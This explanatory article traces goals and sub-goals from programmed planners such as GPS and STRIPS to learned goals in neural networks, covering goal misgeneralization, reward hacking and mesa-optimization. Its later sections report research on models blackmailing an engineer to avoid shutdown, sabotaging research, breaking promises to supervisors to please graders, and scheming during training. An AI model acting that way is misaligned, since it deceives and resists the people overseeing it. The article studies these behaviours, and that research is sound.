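# Sub-goals in learned systems: whether they are well defined, and how learned goals differ from programmed ones

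## Goals and sub-goals written into a program

In artificial intelligence, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. A sub-goal, often called an instrumental goal, is an outcome that the system pursues because it helps reach another goal. A final goal, or terminal goal, is one that the system pursues for its own sake. In the early decades of the field, these terms had a plain meaning because programmers wrote goals into software as data, the software created sub-goals as more data, and anyone could print them out.

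Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the network's behaviour scores well. People still say that these systems have goals and form sub-goals. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that capable systems will adopt gaining control as a sub-goal. It is unclear whether "sub-goal" means the same thing for a neural network as it does for a program. Some researchers think a learned goal is a structure inside the network, some define it by how behaviour responds when circumstances change, and some think that talk of goals only summarises learned habits.

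A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. Everything that acts has a policy, even a thermostat, so having one does not show that a system has a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals from habits by how goals combine with knowledge. For example, a runner who aims to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. The paper presents this as a typical property of goals, not a definition.

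### Means-ends analysis and the goal stack

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. It worked by means-ends analysis, a form of reasoning that Newell and Simon traced back to Aristotle, according to Spector, in *Planning*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Pick an operator that reduces the difference. An operator is an action together with a description of what it requires and what it changes.
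3. If the operator cannot run yet, make its missing preconditions the new sub-goal and go back to the first step.

Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) gives the example of a parent who has to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the goal is distance, which a car can change. But the car will not start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can use a telephone to tell the shop that one is needed.

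A set of course notes, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, turns the story into a small program, much simpler than the original GPS. Each operator has a list of preconditions, a list of conditions that it makes true and a list of conditions that it makes false. At the start the son is at home, the car needs a battery, and the parent has money and a phone book. The only goal is "son at school". If the program takes preconditions in the order in which the notes list them, its goal stack grows to five lines:

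| Line | Condition to bring about | Operator that produces it | Missing precondition, which becomes the next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | son at school | drive son to school | car works |
| 2 | car works | shop installs battery | shop knows problem |
| 3 | shop knows problem | tell shop problem | in communication with shop |
| 4 | in communication with shop | telephone shop | know phone number |
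| 5 | know phone number | look up number | none |

The phone book is at hand, so the program can add its first action to the plan, looking up the number. That makes line 5 true, and the program removes it. Telephoning clears line 4, and describing the problem clears line 3. Back at line 2, the program finds that another precondition, "shop has money", is missing. This becomes the new line 3 until the parent pays the shop. Installing the battery then clears line 2, and driving clears line 1, which empties the stack. The finished plan has six actions, and the parent starts with the one that achieves line 5, the last of the original five sub-goals that the program formed.

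A program can pursue goals and sub-goals with very little code. In *gps1.lisp*, Norvig (1991) reduces the test to one rule: the program achieves a goal if the goal already holds, or if it can apply an appropriate operator. Such a program doesn't use the meaning of the words on the stack, so a programmer could replace "car works" with "X17" everywhere and get the same plan. The string is a sub-goal because of its place on the stack and the loop that reads the stack and acts on it. A programmed goal is therefore one that a person wrote into a system in a form that the system reads and acts on, which excludes a line of text that no code ever reads.

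Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes each goal in the original GPS as a record of the desired state, the means of reaching it and the history of earlier attempts. Each record took up about 100 to 150 words of computer memory and had fields for the goal above it and the sub-goals below. There were three types of goal: transform one expression into another, reduce a difference between two expressions, and apply an operator to an expression.

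Newell traces the program through a small logic problem, in which it must turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Goal 1 is the whole transformation. The program finds that the parts are in the wrong order, so it creates Goal 2, to remove that difference, and Goal 3, to apply the rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The swap works, and Goal 4 is to turn the new expression into the target. The left-hand part now has "implies" where the target has "or". Goal 5 is to remove this difference, and the program first checks that it is smaller than the previous one. The program repeats the cycle once more to put P and Q in the right order, and at Goal 10 it finds no difference left. Goal 10 therefore succeeds, and so in turn do Goals 7, 4 and 1.

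### Logical goals and rules for giving up

STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, kept the GPS strategy but expressed goals in formal logic. In the notation of Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the task of pushing a box to place b becomes

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)),

which reads: there is some object u such that u is a box and u is at b. The goal is met when a theorem prover can derive this formula from the planner's list of facts about the world. The planner keeps its goals in a list, the current sub-goal at the front and the main goal at the end. Every sub-goal on the list is the precondition of an operator that would help with the next entry. When the sub-goal is met, the planner applies that operator to its model of the world and deletes the entry.

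In Nilsson and Fikes's worked example, the robot starts at a, object B at b and object C at c. The main goal is to have B at k and C anywhere but c. The planner picks the operator for pushing C away, which requires the robot to be where C is, so it first adds a move from a to c. It then adds the push and leaves C's destination blank. Pushing B requires the robot to be at b, so the planner fills in the blank with b. The robot arrives there with C and can then push B to k. The three-action plan comes entirely from matching formulas against the effects of operators.

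Planners of this kind assume that only the planned actions change anything. A system that acts over time, in a world where other things happen, needs rules for abandoning a goal. Belief-desire-intention systems have such rules, and are based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as partial plans to which an agent has committed itself. Rao (1996) notes that working systems have tended to represent beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent selects a plan for each top-level goal and a further plan for any step that is itself a sub-goal.

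Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three rules for how long an agent keeps an intention. Let φ be the outcome that the agent intends. BEL(φ) means that the agent believes φ, GOAL(φ) that it has φ as a goal, ◇φ that φ comes true eventually, and "optional" that something holds on at least one possible future. The agent keeps its intention until the condition in the middle column holds:

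| Commitment | Condition for stopping | If φ is "in communication with shop" |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | The agent goes on dialling until it believes that it has reached the shop, even if the line is dead. |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It also stops when it no longer believes that it can get through. |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It also stops when getting through is no longer one of its goals. |

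Open-minded commitment covers the dead line too, because Rao and Georgeff let an agent have only goals it believes possible. An agent can also mix the rules by being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

Their logic also distinguishes what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. An agent can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that pain will inevitably follow, without intending the pain. The same distinction applies to the goal stack. Paying the shop leaves the parent without money, and the operator's description includes this effect, but "have no money" never appears on the stack as a sub-goal because the plan doesn't need it.

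Suppose a neighbour takes the child to school while the parent is still dialling, so the call is no longer needed. The open-minded rule ends the intention if reaching the shop has stopped being a goal, but the system can drop that goal for the right reason only if it keeps track of which goals serve which others. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) let an agent hold an intention relative to its other goals. Most formal models still left this dependency out, a gap that Khan and Lespérance criticise in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*. They argue that an agent should drop a sub-goal when the parent goal is achieved, becomes impossible or is dropped. In their model, an agent takes on ψ as a sub-goal of φ through a special action, adopt(ψ, φ), which it can perform only if φ is already one of its goals.

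### Five features of a programmed sub-goal

Taken together, these systems suggest five features that a sub-goal in a program has, or that its designers at least try to give it. The list is a yardstick for comparing programs with trained networks. It is not an established definition, and none of the works above gives it in this form. The nursery-school stack shows each feature:

1. It is separately readable. Line 4 holds "in communication with shop" and nothing else, and a programmer can print it without printing the rest. Newell asked for more than this in GPS: the program had to be able to start work on any goal, picked at random, from the information in that goal's record.
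2. It has a link to the goal it serves. Line 4 is on the stack because telling the shop about the problem requires contact with the shop, and telling the shop is the operator for line 3. Anyone can follow the chain up to "son at school".
3. It lapses with that goal. Once the neighbour has delivered the child, lines 2 to 5 serve nothing, and the program should clear them.
4. The program replaces it when something blocks it. If the line is dead, and the program also has an operator "walk to shop" that puts the parent in communication with the shop, then "know phone number" gives way to whatever walking requires. Lines 1 to 4 stay as they were.
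5. Editing it changes behaviour in a predictable way. If a programmer deletes "shop knows problem" as soon as it appears, the program will never look up the number, telephone or explain. It will plan to pay, have the battery installed and drive. The plan is a bad one, since the shop has no idea what the money is for, but the programmer could have written it down in advance.

Real programs do not have all five to the same degree, and lapsing is the weakest. The planning loop Spector describes tests only the top of the stack. If the child reached school by other means while the program was working on the phone number, the loop would still work through the telephone call, the payment and the battery, then add the drive to school to the plan. GPS did not clear goals automatically either. It never erased a goal, only moved it to slower storage when memory ran short, and Newell notes that erasing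 one goal would not have erased the goals beneath it.

Replacement also has limits. GPS kept a history with each goal so that a new attempt would try something different from the last. The simplified program in the course notes keeps no such history. If it can get a phone number by asking a friend, but asking the friend requires a known phone number, it can loop forever without using the available phone book.

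Three of the five features come from writing a sub-goal down as data, which makes it readable, easy to edit and easy to link to its parent goal. The other two, lapsing and replacement, depend on the code that reads the data, and a programmer can get that code wrong or leave it out. Someone who watched the parent in the example, and never saw the stack, could still detect these two by noticing that the telephoning stopped once the child was safely at school, or that the parent walked when the line was dead. Reading or editing the sub-goal requires access to the inside of the program. Sub-goals in textbook planners also fail to lapse on time, so it would be unfair to deny that a neural network has sub-goals merely for that reason.

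### Reward, instruction and learned goal

A neural network's policy is spread over its weights, which training changes in small steps towards whatever scores better. No one writes a goal stack into the network, and no training step gives any weight a label such as "car works". If something in the network acts as a sub-goal, researchers have to find it. People also use "the system's goal" to mean at least three different things, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

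A hypothetical network learns to drive a taxi in one town. During training it scores 1 each time it brings a child to the right school and 0 otherwise. It also takes typed requests, such as "go to Elm Street School". Every school in the town happens to have a yellow gate, and nothing else there does.

The score is the reward, the number used during training to rate behaviour and determine how the weights change. Textbooks of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, commonly treat it as the goal itself. Abel and Ho explain that the standard formalism represents an agent's goal as a function that assigns a number to each experience, and treats the agent as maximising the accumulated total. This is a convention for stating a task. The number comes from the training set-up, and the network need not contain a copy of it or keep tracking it after training ends. Reward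 can also fail to express what the designers want. Abel and Ho recount a proof, by Abel and others, that for some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable, no reward that depends only on the most recent state ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

"Go to Elm Street School" is an instruction. The network receives it as input, in what users of language models call a prompt, and a different request leaves the weights unchanged. Of the three things, it looks most like a line on a goal stack, since anyone can read it and change it. But GPS acted on its goals because Newell and his colleagues had written the code that did so, whereas a network acts on an instruction only as far as training has made it respond to such text. Similarly, anyone can read a to-do list that an AI agent writes for itself, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the agent's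 behaviour depends on the list.

A learned goal is one that people attribute to a system because of what training made of it. The taxi may have learned to head for the school that the passenger named. It may instead have learned to head for yellow gates in the part of town that the passenger named, which would have earned the same reward. Or it may have learned a collection of turns that happen to end at schools, in which case it is debatable whether "goal" is the right word. As long as the taxi stays in its town, people can't tell which of these it learned from where it arrives. Then the owner moves it to another town, where the Elm Street School has a green gate and the fire station next door has a yellow one. When a passenger requests the school, the taxi stops at the fire station.

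## How goals emerge from training

Reinforcement learning changes a network by means of a formula, and reward is one factor in it. In REINFORCE, the simplest of what researchers call policy-gradient methods, the weights change after an action by

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s).

Here θ is the weights, R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. πθ(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely.

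Suppose the taxi's policy has a single weight, θ, and makes a single decision, left or right at a junction, with the school on the left. The probability of turning left is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.50 when θ is 0. For this policy, the gradient after a left turn is one minus that probability, so it is also 0.50. The taxi turns left, reaches the school and scores 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.25, and the probability of a left turn rises to about 0.56.

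A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to about 0.62, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.44. So reward scales the change. It is not an input to the policy unless a designer makes it one, and training works even though a policy with one weight cannot represent reward.

A real trip consists of many actions, often with one reward at the end. The basic method multiplies the gradient for every action on the trip by that reward, so a pointless detour on a successful trip also becomes more likely. Over many trips the detour's effect averages out, because other trips succeed without it. But every successful trip in the taxi's town includes driving towards a yellow gate, so the effect of that behaviour does not average out.

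### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued from this mechanism that people should not expect reward to become a trained system's main goal. In Turner's example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the first rewards arrive, the robot's actions come from computations about recognising, gripping and dropping trash, so the updates strengthen those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why it would then press the button itself. No earlier update has strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, and a robot that steers towards a tidy room could foresee that pressing the button would train it to leave the trash where it is.

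The essay also has a behavioural test for what Turner calls a "reward optimizer". Such a system reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

Turner argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the only rewarded spot is also the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This is his reply to the objection that training should produce systems that aim at reward because it selects for systems that collect a lot of it. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures whose main aim is reproductive success.

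Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust actions directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. Some other algorithms provably produce a policy that maximises reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of value estimates for all states and passes the value of a distant reward back, state by state, until the whole table reflects it. But the proofs assume exhaustive coverage, which is impractical for a robot because trying every action even once would soon destroy it.

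A DeepMind experiment supports Turner on one point. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. This agent did receive its past reward as an input, but had never needed to use that information. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and received more and more negative reward.

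The usual reply to Turner grants that nothing in the formula makes reward the goal. It holds that a capable network may come to represent reward and pursue it all the same, because doing so pays. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) develops this idea. A pattern of computation gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces, and several quite different patterns can do equally well:

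- The system pursues reward, or something very close to it.
- The system pursues a long-term outcome of its own, and scores well because it has to get through training first.
- The system has a patchwork of narrower drives, each of which pays off in the situations that trigger it.

Variety in training favours the first two over the patchwork. In an unfamiliar task, a system may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out what would score well, and each success strengthens the general pattern. Speed favours the patchwork, because habits don't require reasoning about reward. The essay doesn't settle which effect is stronger, and says the outcome also depends on the network's tendencies before reinforcement learning began. Turner's robot had no thoughts about reward at the start, so early updates couldn't strengthen any. A language model has already been trained on text about reward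 before its first task, and Turner wrote in 2022 that the effect of this had yet to be analysed.

### Goals that agree on all the training data

The ambiguity between reward and the things that accompany it is a special case of a wider problem, which philosophers and statisticians call underdetermination. Training data rule out some goals but are consistent with many others, and these can lead to very different actions in situations the data don't cover.

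Shah and colleagues show this with a flight-booking example simple enough to work out by hand. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings by searching for three numbers that measure how much she values a higher price, a stop and a night flight. Alice's real values are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The search happens to end on 1, −5 and 2, which are the values of someone who likes expensive night flights. The assistant then books whichever flight has the highest total. The first three rows below show one of Alice's past choices, and the last two show a choice she has never faced.

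| Flight | Total with Alice's values | Total with the learned values |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, price 7 (Alice booked this) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Non-stop, night, price 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of values explain the past booking perfectly. But given a choice between the last two flights, Alice would take the cheap daytime one, while the assistant would book the other. Another hundred past bookings would not help distinguish the two sets of values if Alice had only one non-stop flight to choose from each time, since her dislike of stops would explain every booking.

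Researchers call the result goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from simple breakdown. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so there was no unintended goal to attribute to it. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fit a goal, not that the network contain an internal objective, meaning a criterion represented in the network that it uses to compare options.

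### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

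The agent still picked up some coins, because a runner often hits a coin in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Shah and colleagues ran their own version with a different training method and averaged the results over ten training runs. They found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score.

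"Run to the right" is a proxy, something that coincided with reward in training and that the system pursues instead. But each level also ended at a wall, so the proxy might have been "get to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time.

The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One reward signal had thus produced two proxies, one in the critic and another in the part of the system that chooses actions.

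A little variation in the coin's position during training was enough to change the agent's behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test, and more variation helped further. In the replication, Shah and colleagues scattered the coins over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

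When training is ambiguous, what a network learns also depends on which features it learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training method.

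In their game of keys and chests, the agent scored only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. A planner with "have key" as a sub-goal of "open chest" could drop the sub-goal once it had enough keys. This agent had learned to collect keys regardless of how many chests were left.

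### How much variety is enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why rare exceptions may fail to correct a proxy. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior. If total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing in the other levels. Training never finds the exact optimum, so let ε be the shortfall at which it stops. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy is good enough for training to stop there. For example, if the two goals differ in 1% of levels and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average reward, that average cannot rule out a policy that pursues the proxy.

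The threshold varies. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse under ordinary training learned the proxy goal until about 10% of levels separated it from the intended goal. In the third, 1% was enough. They also tried methods that look for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods train it on more of those levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods they tried produced the intended behaviour with 1% of such levels. In the keys-and-chests game, however, the best possible score was hard to estimate, and one of the methods did worse than ordinary training.

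All these remedies need a person or procedure to create a situation in which the two goals differ and score it correctly. This is impossible for one pair of goals as long as the scoring is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to answer questions from labels that are always correct. The system may learn to give the correct answer or the answer the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. The same holds for "do the task" and "do what the grader will approve", which brings back the dispute about reward.

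### Language models and their graders

Developers train a language model in stages, each of which could contribute something to a goal. First, the model learns to predict text. The update follows the formula above, with the reward fixed at 1 and the next word in the text as the "action", so that word becomes more likely. This stage teaches the model how people and fictional machines pursue what they want. Next, developers train it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, often through a second model that predicts those preferences. Developers intend this stage to make the model helpful, but training on preferences rewards approval, which is a close proxy for helpfulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct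 more often. Finally, the model practises tasks such as mathematics and programming, and an automatic grader scores the results.

The coin experiment has a close counterpart at this last stage. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, and the model chose A 94% of the time. The larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems, although they had received the same reward for the same data.

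Some models could still do the mathematics. In 19% of its test answers, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct number in its written reasoning and then chose a wrong option, usually A. The habit of choosing A also extended beyond mathematics. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between honest work and something harmful, it picked the harmful option 84% of the time if that was option A and never if it was option B. "Choose A" looks more like a heuristic than a goal. A heuristic is a learned rule that links a kind of situation to a kind of action without comparing outcomes.

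Shuffling the answers will not reveal whether a model pursues the grader's approval, so that requires a different test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. They further trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and papers. In one set, graders reward finishing the task by any means, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

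They applied this to saved stages of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which later turns out to be necessary for the task. A late stage of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 9% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. In tests of programming style, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

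This is strong evidence that a model can represent reward and act on it. It does not settle whether the model pursues reward for its own sake, because the measure also counts a model that pleases the grader in order to protect some other aim. Cheating is not enough to show reward-seeking either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can cheat from narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult software tests to be skipped. One of their transcripts comes close to Turner's test, though it is a single chosen example. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model reasoned about this and answered 4. Turner was right that reward does not become the goal by definition, but as a forecast for language models, his argument looks weaker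 than it did in 2022.

### Teaching Claude why

If many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, developers need training whose effects carry over to situations unlike those in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that its models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three invented scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

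| Further training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

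The first kind of example always showed the right action but had little effect. Adding reasons helped a great deal, but training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test and not in a separate automated audit. The advice data resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet training on the advice data matched the best test result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best in the audit.

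Two released models fit the pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

An example of an AI declining to blackmail an engineer fits the goals "act ethically" and "decline when an email reveals an affair" equally well. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer goals. This plausibly explains the results, and the researchers suspected something similar, but the quality of the writing also mattered. When they left out a step in which Claude revised the advice to better match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

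Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that reward was mostly not the cause of the original misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. They think that in the test the model relied on what it had learned from predicting text, and continued a dramatic story as a fictional AI might. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They then trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the test. In one experiment this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

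The documents a model is trained on can determine which values it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. A model's stated values can also depend on how the question is worded. After the constitution training, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the difference was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

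## The view that a learned goal is a structure inside the network

Since neither a system's behaviour in training nor its own description of its values is enough to determine its goal, some researchers look for the goal in the computation that produces the behaviour. In their view, the taxi that stopped at the fire station had the goal of reaching yellow gates only if its network compared possible destinations and ranked those with yellow gates higher. If the network contained only a collection of learned turns, the taxi had no goal, regardless of where it stopped.

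*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard statement of this view. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no goal in this sense, because the search for a way to do so was carried out by its designer.

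Training can therefore involve two optimizers. The training procedure searches through settings of the weights and scores them by reward or a similar measure, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The resulting network may also run a search, perhaps through plans, and score the options by its own criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and its criterion the mesa-objective, or internal objective. No programmer writes the internal objective, and it may be a proxy for the base objective.

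An observer can also infer a goal from behaviour alone, which the paper calls the behavioural objective. Every object trivially has one, since even a brick behaves as it would if its goal were to behave like a brick. An internal objective is more informative because the system computes its actions from it, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. The main attraction of the view is that it would explain goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new setting. A collection of habits would be more likely to produce incoherent behaviour there.

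### Sub-goals in an internal search

The 2019 definition doesn't mention sub-goals, but it implies an account of them. Suppose that the taxi's network does search, and that its internal objective gives 1 to plans that end with the child at school and 0 to all others. The battery is low. Driving straight to school would leave the taxi stranded in a side street, so that plan scores 0. Going to the charging station first scores 1. A full battery earns nothing in itself, but the search favours it because of where it leads. If O is the internal objective, the value of an intermediate state s is

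V(s) = max O(outcome), taken over all the plans that continue from s.

A sub-goal is then an intermediate state that the search favours because of how the objective scores what follows. On this account, it has several features of a programmed sub-goal. If the charging station is closed, the search finds another one. If a neighbour takes the child to school, charging no longer improves any plan's score, and the sub-goal lapses the next time the network searches, whereas a goal stack needs extra code to remove it.

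Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to vacuum the floor, so the robot cleans well. But the clean floor its designers wanted is only a sub-goal for the robot, and when it later comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. One network maximises button presses and another maximises lamplight. Both press the button as often as they can, but pressing is a final goal for the first network and a sub-goal for the second, only because their internal objectives differ.

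On this view, sub-goals are therefore well defined only if some identifiable part of the computation is the search and some part is the objective. Someone who found only the search could see that it favoured button presses, but not whether it favoured them as a means to getting light. An objective without a search isn't enough either. The critic in the CoinRun experiment scored positions in the game but did not compare possible moves and pick one.

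### When training should produce a search

A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly without search. For chess and Go, the best programs in 2019 used a search that programmers had written, guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to argue that varied tasks favour search.

They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on a world with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs costs training f(x) bits. The rest of the budget goes into tuning habits, and has to cover all N situations. Each situation therefore receives

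(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that a search worth 20 bits costs 600 to build:

| Different situations | Bits for each, habits only | Bits for each, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 |

With more than 30 situations, the search is the better choice. But in the model, a habit learned in one situation is useless in all the others, which exaggerates the advantage of the search. A driver who learns to brake at red lights in one town, for example, can do it in another.

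A second argument is that if training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. A method for solving any maze can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. Search is more likely in larger networks, which can represent more algorithms, and in networks that can store intermediate results. Learning to predict people may also make search more likely, because a network that models how people choose actions to reach their goals could reuse the same machinery for its own choices.

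Two things make a network less likely to learn search. Training changes the weights in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may earn no reward. Pressure for speed also favours habits over search, just as it favours them over reasoning about reward. The 2019 paper said that most networks were probably collections of well-tuned heuristics, partly because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Some language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them more time and a kind of memory, so conditions favour search more than they did then.

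### The goal slot

Many arguments about advanced AI also assume that a system's goal can change while its abilities stay the same. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examines this assumption in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. In the section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, he describes the assumed system as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of knowledge about the world and the ability to reason from ends to means. If training puts a new goal in the slot, the engine pursues that one just as well. The General Problem Solver fits this description because its loop works on whatever goal a programmer gives it.

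Carlsmith calls it "a very open question" whether neural networks fit this view. He describes a system's goal-directedness as clean if its cognition divides into a goal and an engine, and messy if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by different situations. In a messy system, it is hard to say which parts are final goals, which are sub-goals, and which are abilities or beliefs.

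Carlsmith sees this as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can often make a decent first attempt at a task someone has just described to them, so they must have something like a reusable engine. But they also take cookies without deciding to when they pass the jar. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail in cryptocurrency markets.

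Values and abilities can also be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If a network's values and abilities are linked like this, training can't turn one goal into another with a small adjustment in one place.

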